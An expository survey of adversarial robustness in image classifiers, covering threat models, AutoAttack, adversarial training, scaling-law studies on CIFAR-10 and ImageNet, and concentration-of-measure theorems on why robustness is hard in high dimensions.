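# Geometric methods for robustness in neural networks, and where they help when scale alone does not

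## Robustness, adversarial examples and the geometry of a classifier

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights, which training sets so that the outputs fit a collection of examples. Networks that classify images do well on new images from the same source as their training data, but they mostly lack robustness, the ability to keep giving right answers when the input changes in a way that should not matter. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it, and that the same change could cause errors in a second network trained on a different part of the data.

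One response to adversarial examples has been scale, with more weights, more training data and more computation. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the best accuracy on unaltered images is about 100 per cent. Accuracy under attack is much lower. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) set a record of 74 per cent and forecast that scale alone would not close the gap. Geometric methods instead work on where natural images lie, how a network divides up the space around them, and how fast its output can change from one point to the next.

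### Images as points, classifiers as regions

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. These values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, are the coordinates of the image as a point in a space with 3,072 axes. The number of axes is called the ambient dimension. A small edit to the image moves the point a short distance in some direction.

A classifier computes a score for each class at every point in the input space and picks the class with the highest score. This divides the space into regions separated by decision boundaries, the surfaces where the winning class changes. The margin at a point is the difference between the two highest scores, and it shrinks to zero at the boundary. The margin is measured in units of score, but the size of a change to an image is a distance between images. *DeepFool* (2015), which introduced a method for finding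 very small attacks, therefore defined a classifier's robustness at an image as the length of the smallest change that alters the predicted label, which is the distance to the nearest decision boundary.

Converting a margin into a distance requires knowing how fast the scores can change. The gradient of a function at a point lists its slope along each axis, and so gives the direction of fastest increase. The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input between any two points. If the top class leads by m, and its lead over any rival has Lipschitz constant L, then no step shorter than m/L can change the answer. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) applies the same division partway through a network, converting a safe radius ρ among the internal features into a safe radius ρ/L among the inputs, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the map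 from inputs to features. Because L is a worst case over the whole space, m/L can be far smaller than the true distance to the boundary.

Input curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves. When curvature is low, both an attacker and someone trying to prove robustness can use the gradient at an image to predict the classifier's behavior nearby. As curvature increases, these predictions become unreliable at shorter distances from the image.

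Natural images fill very little of this space. An image made of 3,072 random values looks like static. Natural images are usually assumed to lie near a low-dimensional set called the data manifold, whose intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying on it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated this dimension for the images in each CIFAR-10 class. A method that counts the directions with substantial variance gave about 10, and one that uses distances between neighbouring images gave about 20. By either estimate, almost all of the 3,072 directions lead off the manifold, to regions with no training data.

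An out-of-distribution input, such as a photograph from an unfamiliar type of camera, comes from a different source than the training data and involves no attacker. Pure noise is an extreme case. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave 1,000 random noise images to a CIFAR-10 network. The network assigned 93.4 per cent of them to some class with a probability above one half, and its average confidence in those cases was 84.4 per cent. Such an input can be far from every natural image, whereas an adversarial input starts from a natural image and stays close to it, so a fix for one problem may not help with the other.

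### What an attacker may do, and how to count successes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it, though a person would not. Researchers define "slightly" with a threat model, which specifies the changes an attacker may make. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), the attacker may submit any valid image within a distance ε of the original.

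Most of the literature uses two distances. L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps. An attacker can change every value by the full eight steps at once, so the allowed set is a box around the image. L2 distance is straight-line length, with a usual limit of 0.5, and its allowed set is a ball. Neither set contains the other. A corner of the box is about 1.74 from the centre, more than three times the L2 limit, while an L2 attacker can change a single pixel value by 0.5, about sixteen times the L-infinity limit. Robustness under one threat model therefore does not guarantee robustness under the other.

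Both distances are imperfect proxies for whether a person would still give an image the same label. In a small study with human volunteers, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that roughly a tenth of the adversarial images made to attack their best network no longer fit their original labels.

Strictly defined, robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which no allowed change produces an error. Nobody can check every point in a 3,072-dimensional box, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the images still classified correctly. Salvatore and colleagues point out that the result is an upper bound, because a better attack could succeed where the known ones failed.

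Croce and Hein showed how loose that bound can be with AutoAttack, now the standard test, which combines four attacks that need no tuning. Two follow the gradient and adjust their own step size, each with a different measure of success. The third looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, and the fourth uses random search without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. On 49 published models with no random component, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One defence for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, fell from a reported 64.25 per cent to zero.

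Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test, and there is good reason to treat it as no more than that. A defence can disrupt the gradients that attacks follow without removing any adversarial examples, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls gradient masking. The remedy is an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one built after the defence is completely specified, with full knowledge of it, and limited only by the threat model. Even adaptive attacks are easy to do badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences whose developers had attempted adaptive evaluations. They found that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen and concluded that adaptive evaluation cannot be automated. An AutoAttack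 score therefore deserves more trust for a conventional network than for one with an unusual component that the four attacks were never designed to handle.

### Adversarial training

The defence that has held up best is to train on attacked inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

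min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image with correct label y, δ for the change to the image, and S for the set of changes that the threat model allows. L is the loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and E is the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed change that gives the highest loss on an image. The trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that keep the average of this worst-case loss low. If the loss were close to zero for every allowed change, no attack within the threat model could succeed.

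Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a real network, so training uses an approximation called projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point in the box, moves every pixel value a small fixed amount in whichever direction raises the loss, pulls any value that has left the box back into it, and repeats. "20-step PGD" means twenty repetitions, and more steps usually make a stronger attack. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single full-size step. Each training iteration needs a new attack because the weights have changed. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an iteration with ten attack steps takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

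On CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 8/255, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way classified 87.3 per cent of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1 per cent under the one-step attack, 50.0 per cent under 7-step PGD and 45.8 per cent under 20-step PGD. The same design reached 95.2 per cent on clean images with ordinary training, so the robust training reduced clean accuracy. The robustness largely held up when Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 network from this line of work, with robust accuracy falling from a reported 47.04 per cent to 44.04.

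Mądry and colleagues also explained geometrically why adversarial training is hard. A simple boundary may separate two sets of points but still cut through the boxes of allowed perturbations around them. Separating the boxes takes a more complicated boundary, and so a larger network. In their experiments, small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training of the same networks worked.

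### The linear example

A single linear score is enough to show the main reason a change too small to notice can move a network's output. Suppose the score multiplies each of an image's 3,072 pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights all have the same magnitude, some positive and some negative, and the weight vector has an L2 norm of 1, then each weight has magnitude 1/√3072, or about 0.018.

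Suppose an attacker changes every pixel value by 8/255, about 0.031, matching the sign of each change to the sign of the pixel's weight. Each pixel then adds 0.031 × 0.018 to the score, and all 3,072 contributions total about 1.74. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.03. Both edits change every pixel by the same amount, but matching the signs has about 55 times the effect, which is roughly the square root of 3,072.

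The near-cancellation of random signs is an example of concentration of measure, and it gets stronger as the dimension grows. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 388. Equal weights favour the attacker most, and if the score depended on only one pixel, the ratio would be 1.

The example also shows why the threat model matters. The score's Lipschitz constant is 1 in L2 distance and about 55 in L-infinity distance. An image whose score is 1 above the threshold is therefore safe from an L2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 but vulnerable to an L-infinity attacker with a budget of 8/255.

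In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attributed adversarial examples to the near-linearity of deep networks, whereas earlier guesses had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. They argued that designers build networks from nearly linear parts because such parts are easy to train, but that small changes to many inputs of a nearly linear function can add up to a large change in its output. If a linear score has n inputs and weights of average size m, an attacker who changes each input by ε can shift the score by εmn. This shift grows with the number of pixels even when the change to each pixel stays fixed.

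Their experiments were consistent with the linear explanation. On MNIST with a limit of 0.25 per pixel, the one-step attack gave an ordinary network an error rate of 89.4 per cent. Training the network on images with random noise of the same size lowered the error under attack only to 86.2 per cent, while training on one-step attacks lowered it to 17.9 per cent. The linear example would predict this difference, since random noise almost never points in the harmful direction. The explanation could also account for attacks carrying over between networks, if different networks learn roughly the same linear rule from the same task. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both got an attacked image wrong, they agreed on the wrong class 84.6 per cent of the time.

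The 17.9 per cent figure covers only the kind of attack the network had trained on. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on large one-step attacks had no robustness to PGD.

That finding points to the main objection to the linear account. If the loss were linear across the box, a single full-size step would reach the worst corner and further steps would add nothing. Yet on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, twenty steps lowered accuracy by ten percentage points more than one step did. Salvatore and colleagues count the superiority of multi-step attacks as the result that is hard to explain with the linear account.

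In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the assumption that a network is nearly linear between an image and its adversarial version. Many networks are piecewise linear, which means they are exactly linear within each of a huge number of small cells. Sotoudeh and Thakur devised a way to find every cell that a straight line crosses. They found many cells between an image and its one-step adversarial version, and the line joining the two tended to cross more cells than a line in a random direction did. Different cells can have similar gradients, but the gradient along this line differed from the gradient at the image by more than 250 per cent on average.

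The strict version of the linearity explanation is wrong, at least for the networks that Sotoudeh and Thakur examined. Many tiny coordinated changes to an input do still add up, and their direction matters far more than their size. But Goodfellow and colleagues' hope that more nonlinear models would resist attack looks weaker. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained for robustness crossed up to five times fewer cells than ordinary ones, which makes them more linear near the data. A function can be both linear and robust if its slope is small.

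### Flatness in weight space

The word "flat" is confusing here because it refers to two different spaces. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) calls a loss flat when it changes little as the input moves away from an image. This is flatness in input space, where attacks happen. In much of the literature on why networks generalise, a flat loss is one that changes little under small changes to the network's weights, with the inputs held fixed. From here on, "flatness" has only this second meaning.

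A flat minimum does not by itself make a network robust. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) argues that flatness of the ordinary loss cannot be expected to track robustness, and measures how the loss on adversarial examples responds to changes in the weights. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) showed formally that flatness gives some protection close to an input but none further out. They also observed that adversarial examples often sit in large flat regions where the network is confidently wrong.

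Even the local guarantee is in dispute. Opazo shows that the derivation drops a term that vanishes on average over the training set but not for each example. In a three-example counterexample, the bound understates the increase in loss by a factor of more than 210. The omission also matters in real networks. Across five trained CIFAR-10 networks and 2,048 test images, shifting the network's internal features by up to 0.3 per cent in the direction that raises the loss fastest always raised the loss by more than the curvature term allowed.

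Opazo also raises a more basic objection. Adding the same vector to every class's weights in the final layer shifts all the scores at a given input by the same amount. This leaves every predicted probability unchanged but can make the flatness measure arbitrarily large. Input-space geometry is unaffected, because two sets of weights that produce the same probabilities everywhere have the same decision boundaries and margins, and their loss has the same gradient and curvature at every input.

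## Scaling studies on image models: what size, data and compute buy

Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's loss to its size and the amount of training data. Researchers use them to predict how much a larger network and more images would improve the results of adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and their results are the most detailed evidence on how much robustness to worst-case attacks scale can provide.

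### A scaling law for adversarial training

They trained eight WideResNets, a common design in this field, with between 6 and 316 million weights. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used generative models to make between 5 and 100 million synthetic ones. Each network saw almost every image just once, perturbed by ten steps of PGD with the usual limit of 8/255. They also varied the quality of the synthetic images, measured by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a statistical distance between generated and real images. Lower is better, and zero is a perfect match. Their seven generators had FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65.

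The main formula has three terms:

L = A/N^α + B'/D^β + E'

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and L is a loss that combines performance on clean and attacked test images. A/N^α is the loss added by having too small a network, and B'/D^β is the loss added by having too few images. E' is a floor, the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images. With the fitted exponents α = 0.24 and β = 0.23, making the network ten times larger reduces A/N^α by about 42 per cent, and using ten times as many images reduces B'/D^β by about 41 per cent.

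Image quality does change it. The fit gives E' = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16 and B' = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28, so with poorer images the floor is higher and adding more of them helps less. Bartoldson and colleagues then converted loss to accuracy with a straight line, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 L. Accuracy here means the share of test images still classified correctly under 40-step PGD, which tends to be about one point higher than under AutoAttack. Putting the floor into that line gives the most that unlimited scale could achieve at each level of quality:

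| FID of the training images | Floor E' | Highest accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14.26 | 0.74 | 70% |
| 6.79 | 0.67 | 76% |
| 1.65 (their best generator) | 0.56 | 84% |
| 0 (hypothetical) | 0.48 | 90% |

The bottom row shows the predicted plateau near 90 per cent, which assumes a perfect generator. With the best generator available, the same formula predicts a plateau at about 84 per cent.

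The constants also imply that more scale adds little accuracy near the frontier. For a network with 316 million weights trained on 100 million of the best images, the size term is about 0.06, the data term 0.11 and the floor 0.56. Together they correspond to an accuracy of 71 per cent. Ten times the weights would add about 2 points, and ten times the images a little over 3. Doing both would take a hundred times the compute.

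The formula can also be used to divide a fixed amount of compute between network size and training data. With good synthetic data, the best plan is to increase weights and images at about the same rate, and earlier record holders had used networks that were too large for their training sets. With the same compute as the previous record run, a network with 79 million weights reached 71.59 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69 per cent for the previous record network, which had 267 million weights. The new record of 73.71 per cent came from a network with 366 million weights, trained on 500 million samples using a little over 10^21 arithmetic operations.

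Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, even with unlimited perfect data. That is nearly a billion times the compute of the record run, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end 2024 processors. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates over many orders of magnitude. By their constants, accuracy with that much compute would be about 89 per cent and still rising slowly.

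The height of the plateau is also uncertain, because it depends on the formula. A variant fitted to all seven generators has a loss floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the plateau to about 87 per cent. The researchers also fitted a plain power law, which has no floor. For images of nearly the best quality at 10^25 operations, the power law predicts a loss of 0.50 (roughly 88 per cent accuracy), while the main formula predicts 0.61 (roughly 80 per cent). No run on CIFAR-10 has come near that budget, so we can't tell from the curves alone whether there is a plateau.

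### When the attacked image no longer fits its label

The human study provides independent evidence for a limit on accuracy. Three members of the research team and OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the record network had got wrong. The people got about 64 per cent of them right on average, and GPT-4 got 44 per cent. If people also got the other 7,371 images right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46 per cent. This figure is close to Bartoldson and colleagues' plateau, which they take as a sign that the plateau comes from bad test images and not from an error in the scaling law.

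The estimate that a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their labels is the human error rate, which also includes ordinary slips. In a stricter count, an image was valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one got it right with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3 per cent of the test set. In 39 per cent of the invalid cases, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. For these images, the box of allowed changes includes some that would lead a person to change the label, so a classifier that gave the original label everywhere in the box would be wrong by human standards.

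A score of 100 per cent is therefore the wrong target, but the invalid images explain very little of the gap between networks and people. Removing them raises the record network's score to 79.49 per cent and the human estimate to 96.46 per cent, so the gap stays at about 17 points.

The study's human figure is limited evidence because it comes from three researchers who know the dataset, a small and unusual sample. It is also not a worst-case score, because the attack searched for changes that would fool the network, not the people.

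### How much compute alone buys

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, asked a narrower question, about the return on training compute. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, with 36 to 266 million weights, between one and ten attack steps per training image, and either one million synthetic images or none. They then sorted the runs by compute and fitted a curve to the best AutoAttack accuracy in each band:

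accuracy = 50.86 × compute^0.01

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 1.023, so an accuracy of 60 per cent would rise to 61.4 per cent. Emissions grew almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95.

This curve overestimates the compute needed for further gains. It implies that going from 60 to 74 per cent would take more than a billion times the compute, but Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74 per cent with, by a rough calculation, about 30 times the compute of the largest of these 320 runs. They also had 300 million distinct synthetic images instead of one million. The exponent describes training recipes that were short of data, and Debenedetti and colleagues observed that runs with synthetic images scaled better.

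Details of the training recipe mattered more than compute in this range. Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce a published network with a robust accuracy of 63.58 per cent and got 59.92, despite checking their code and settings carefully. On their scaling curve, a difference that large corresponds to more than a hundredfold change in compute. They acknowledge that they ran each configuration only once, without confidence intervals, and on one small dataset.

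### Where robust accuracy stands in 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack and lowers a network's score when someone finds a stronger attack. In April 2026 the network with 73.71 per cent robust accuracy was still first for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the list had no entry dated after 2024. Clean accuracy has risen along with robust accuracy, from 87.14 per cent for the early network by Mądry and colleagues to 93.68 per cent for the leader.

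The runner-up, MeanSparse, adds an operation to Bartoldson and colleagues' network. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.28 per cent, which would be a record, but an attack that works around the added operation lowers it to 73.10 per cent, slightly below the original network's accuracy.

On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, researchers usually halve the limit to 4/255. The best network in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) had a robust accuracy of 47.60 per cent. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled 186 robust networks from RobustBench, and the 30 for ImageNet had a similar mean robust accuracy of 46.69 per cent. Its chart captions give a range of 26 to 64 per cent for ImageNet, but the upper figure may be unreliable because the captions for CIFAR-10 contradict the paper's own tables.

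Bunzel mainly studies how much clean accuracy robust networks lose. The last column below compares each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design.

| Dataset and limit | Robust networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
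| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |

CIFAR-100 has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, and both clean and robust accuracy are far lower on it. Results on CIFAR-10 are therefore a poor guide to how well the same methods work on harder tasks.

About half of the design comparisons use a related network because nobody had published a figure for the exact one, although all 30 ImageNet comparisons are exact. Compared with the best ordinary classifiers of any design, the average loss of clean accuracy is larger, at 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on ImageNet. For the ten most robust networks, it is about 6 and 13 points. The leading networks, most of which are large and recent, tend to be better on both clean and attacked images. Scale has reduced the clean accuracy that networks lose in becoming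 robust, but they still lose some.

### Large models and changes that nobody optimised

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) used a different kind of test and found a much steeper benefit from size. It covered 36 ImageNet classifiers that had not gone through adversarial training, with 20 million to 2.9 billion weights and training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The study measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that a network gets wrong after an attack alters them. This rate fell by 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in weights and by 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in data.

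Larger networks also tended to have larger training sets, so those two slopes partly measure the same effect. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the slope for weights stayed at 12.5 points and the slope for data fell to 0.46. Careful selection of images seemed to matter more than their number. The largest DINOv2 network, trained on 142 million curated images, had the lowest average success rate, at 10.3 per cent. Networks trained on about 155 times as many images came close to that rate but did no better.

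We can infer little about worst-case attacks from the slope of 13 points, because none of the tests involved a search for the most harmful change. The average covers six categories: random shifts in colour and brightness, two families of semi-transparent geometric masks, manipulations with added objects, common image corruptions, and artistic renditions of the same classes. Many of these changes are large and obvious, but a change's direction can matter far more than its size, as in the linear example. The ordinary network that RobustBench lists for comparison classifies 94.78 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and none under AutoAttack. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work, so their study does not test whether larger networks without adversarial training resist them any better.

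The fitted line also cannot continue for long, because it would reach a success rate of zero at about 35 billion weights, a size that some language models passed years ago.

People did better than any network on the masks. Six volunteers stayed above 93 per cent accuracy at every opacity, while at the highest opacity even the best networks missed about 13 per cent of the images that people got right. One of the two networks closest to human performance was a ResNet-50, a small network with 26 million weights that Zimmerli and colleagues had fine-tuned on masked images. This targeted training made up for the network's small size, but only for that kind of change. The benefit carried over to masks with new shapes and angles but not to masks with new colours.

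Image models also have trouble recognising objects by their outlines. In September 2026 a New York University team led by Biyu J. He published a study in *iScience* that compared people with more than 200 networks. *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) reports that the team altered overall shape, internal parts and texture separately, and that people beat every network when overall shape was the only cue. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, a smaller study published in *PLOS ONE* the same year, found a similar gap. When an image combined the outline of one object with the texture of another, people identified the shape in 87 per cent of trials and five leading networks in 35 per cent. The tasks differed somewhat because the people were told which cue to use.

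The *iScience* comparison does not establish Voss's claim that the result reflects a structural problem that more data and larger models will not fix. Every network fell short, but the gap could still close slowly as networks grow, and ruling this out would require plotting the gap against network size. The result also concerns the geometry of the pictured object, so it is not direct evidence about margins or curvature in the input space.

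### Three ways in which scale can fall short

People who say that scale will not solve robustness may mean that accuracy will stop rising, that it will rise so slowly that large gains are unaffordable, or that it will rise but no one will be able to rule out a better attack. Geometric methods can help in a different way in each case.

The evidence for a plateau is the fitted floor. Part of that floor comes from imperfect synthetic images, which better generators could fix. Another part comes from test images whose labels no longer fit, and a smoother classifier would be marked wrong on those too. A different threat model could help, with a set of allowed changes that stops where people would change the label instead of a box of the same size around every image. Bartoldson and colleagues call for attacks of this kind. Finding the right set is a geometric problem, but it concerns human perception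 more than the network. So a plateau near human performance is a weak argument for geometric defences, because if networks reached it, a defence could add little on this benchmark.

The case for geometry is stronger where the problem is the amount of compute required. Because the exponents are so small, halving both the size term and the data term would have the same effect as using about 370 times as much compute. Building in a useful constraint, such as a low slope near the data or a known symmetry, might achieve some of that, because the network would not have to learn the constraint from examples. The next section covers theorems about how large a robust network must be, which bear on the same question. A fair test would compare the geometric method with plain adversarial training at equal compute and with the same synthetic images.

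But the same arithmetic applies to any improvement to the recipe, geometric or not. Most of the progress at the top of RobustBench has come from synthetic images, larger networks and a better balance between the two. The five leading entries all depend on networks trained with at least 50 million synthetic images.

Geometry has its clearest advantage when someone needs a guarantee. A bound on the Lipschitz constant gives a proof of robustness that covers even attacks nobody has thought of yet, while robust accuracy measured with known attacks is not a proof, however much the network is trained. Scale may still matter here, because larger networks might have better certificates, a question for the section on Lipschitz networks. Guarantees have come with lower accuracy on clean images. One older verifiable network on RobustBench gets only 44.73 per cent of clean images right, though its proven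 robust accuracy of 32.24 per cent almost equals its 32.64 per cent under AutoAttack.

Supporters of scale can reply that adversarially trained networks have resisted attacks well without proofs. When RobustBench recorded a stronger attack on a conventional network, the score fell by at most 0.13 points. The large drops all involved networks with unusual components, such as one containing a differential equation, whose score fell from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent. A network that has withstood years of attacks may be good enough for many uses.

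Supporters of scaling can also point to other ways of using compute. For language models, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger models need less compute for defence relative to the compute used in their original training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that models that take both images and text can become more robust when they use extra computation to answer, and that the benefit depends on how closely the attacked input resembles the training data. On this view, the gains are steady, compute keeps getting cheaper, and a geometric method that takes years to develop may be overtaken before it is ready.

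The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 listed on RobustBench rose from 44 per cent for the early network to about 66 per cent in 2020, 71 in 2023 and 74 in 2024, and has not risen since. The lack of further gains fits the small returns that the scaling laws predict. But the list has no later entries of any kind, so it could equally mean that nobody has submitted a larger run.

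## Theorems about robustness in high dimensions

Several theorems suggest that robust accuracy may also have a mathematical limit. They show that for some kinds of data, if a classifier makes any mistakes, almost every input is close to one that it misclassifies. Other theorems set a minimum size for a model that fits its training data smoothly. Both groups rely on concentration of measure, which also explains why random signs nearly cancel in the linear example.

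### Why almost every point is near the boundary

The unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions is the set of points at distance 1 from the origin. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so they average 1/3,072, and a typical coordinate has a size of about 0.018. A plane through the origin cuts the sphere in half, and a point's distance from the plane is the size of its coordinate in the perpendicular direction. That distance averages about 0.014, and about 95 per cent of points lie within 0.035 of the plane. Two random points are nearly always about 1.41 apart, because their directions are almost perpendicular. The average point is therefore about a hundred times closer to the plane than to another random point.

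Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use a classical bound that makes this precise. Start with half of the unit sphere in n dimensions and add every point within a distance ε of it. The enlarged set covers at least this share of the sphere:

1 − √(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

For n = 3,072, a distance of 0.05 is enough to cover 98.6 per cent, and a distance of 0.1 covers all but about one point in seven million. On a globe, where n is 3, a distance of 0.1 covers only 55 per cent.

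Changing the shape of the boundary does not help. By the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere, among all sets that cover at least half of it, a half sphere has the smallest area after adding every point within a given distance.

### From a few errors to errors near most points

Shafahi and colleagues apply this to a classifier that assigns at most half of the sphere to some class. The other classes then have at least half, so enlarging their region by ε covers nearly the whole sphere. Only the few points left over are safe, meaning that the classifier gets them right and no step of length ε changes the label. Most of the class's images could still lie in that small safe set, so the theorem assumes that the density of the class is nowhere more than V times the uniform density. The fraction of the class that is safe is then at most V times the fraction of the sphere left over.

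Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar result for images, which lie in a cube because each pixel value is between 0 and 1. In L2 distance, at least 1 − U × exp(−2πε²)/(2πε) of a class is either misclassified or within ε of another label, where U is the highest density of the class. If ten classes each fill a tenth of the cube evenly, U is 10, and at least 99.7 per cent of each class is misclassified or within a distance of 1 of another label, although the cube's diagonal is about 55. For L-infinity attacks of 8/255, the same formula gives a negative lower bound, which is uninformative. A better proof could not improve the L-infinity bound much, because Shafahi and colleagues found sets that grow almost as slowly as it allows.

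In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) start from the classifier's errors instead of its class regions. Their argument has two steps:

1. Suppose that the points within a distance b of an error make up less than half of the space. The rest of the space is then more than half, so by concentration almost every point lies within b of it. If the error region is larger than the small share left over, some error must lie within b of the rest. But the rest consists of points that are farther than b from every error, which is a contradiction. So at least half of the space lies within b of an error.
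2. Since this set covers at least half of the space, enlarging it once more covers nearly everything.

If a classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of points on the 3,072-dimensional sphere, 99 per cent of points lie within about 0.10 of an error. Cutting the error rate to one in a million raises that distance only to about 0.15, so better accuracy improves robustness very little here. The argument also works for many other distributions, including Gaussians and, if distance is measured by how many coordinates change, any distribution whose coordinates are independent.

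Dohmatob (2019), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, assumes that each class separately satisfies a transport inequality, which relates the effort of reshaping the class's distribution into another one to the relative entropy between the two. Gaussians satisfy it, as do uniform distributions on spheres and the outputs of a smooth generative model fed with Gaussian noise. The inequality's constant σ acts as the noise level of the class. If a classifier has error rate e on the class, its robust accuracy falls rapidly once the attacker can move an input by more than σ√(2 log(1/e)).

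For images this distance could be very large, because σ must be at least the standard deviation of the class in its most variable direction. Suppose the average brightness of a class's images has a standard deviation of 0.1. Brightening an image moves all 3,072 values together, so the standard deviation in that direction is 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5. With a 1 per cent error rate, the theorem then applies only beyond an L2 distance of about 17, more than thirty times the usual limit of 0.5.

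Dohmatob also gives an L-infinity version in which the critical distance is smaller by a factor of √n, or about 55 for CIFAR-10. That version cannot hold for every classifier. If a class is Gaussian with the same spread in every pixel, and a classifier's errors depend on a single pixel, an L-infinity attacker has to move that pixel as far as an L2 attacker does, so the factor is 1. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) proved in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* that error regions of this kind grow the most slowly for such a Gaussian.

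| Result | Assumption about the data | Assumption about the classifier | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Each class has a bounded density on a sphere or cube | It gives the class at most half of the space | Most of the class is misclassified or near another label |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | The inputs as a whole have concentration of measure | Its error rate exceeds a threshold that shrinks quickly as the dimension grows | Most inputs are near an error |
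| Dohmatob | Each class satisfies a transport inequality | It makes some errors on the class | Robust accuracy collapses beyond a distance set by σ |

The definitions of failure differ too. Shafahi and colleagues count a failure whenever a small change to the input changes the classifier's label, even if the correct label also changes, so a perfect classifier would fail when the classes fill the cube. Mahloujifar and colleagues count a failure only when the classifier is wrong about the altered input. The two definitions agree if small changes never alter the correct label.

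### Does "inevitable" apply to images?

People seem to be a counterexample because they score highly on attacked CIFAR-10 images, but those scores do not come from a worst-case test. If human vision is robust, the theorems' assumptions must fail for natural images.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have nearly all its images in a tiny part of the input space. Points that are safe from perturbations of size ε lie at least ε inside their class region, and removing a layer of thickness ε from a high-dimensional region removes almost all its volume. A ball of radius 1 in n dimensions keeps only (1 − ε)^n of its volume. If we scale CIFAR-10 images to fit inside such a ball, the L2 perturbation limit of 0.5 becomes about 0.009, and less than a trillionth of the ball's volume is left.

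Pal and colleagues use "concentrated" to describe data packed into a small volume, which makes robustness possible. The term is confusing here because concentration of measure means nearly the opposite, that every sizeable set is close to almost all of the data.

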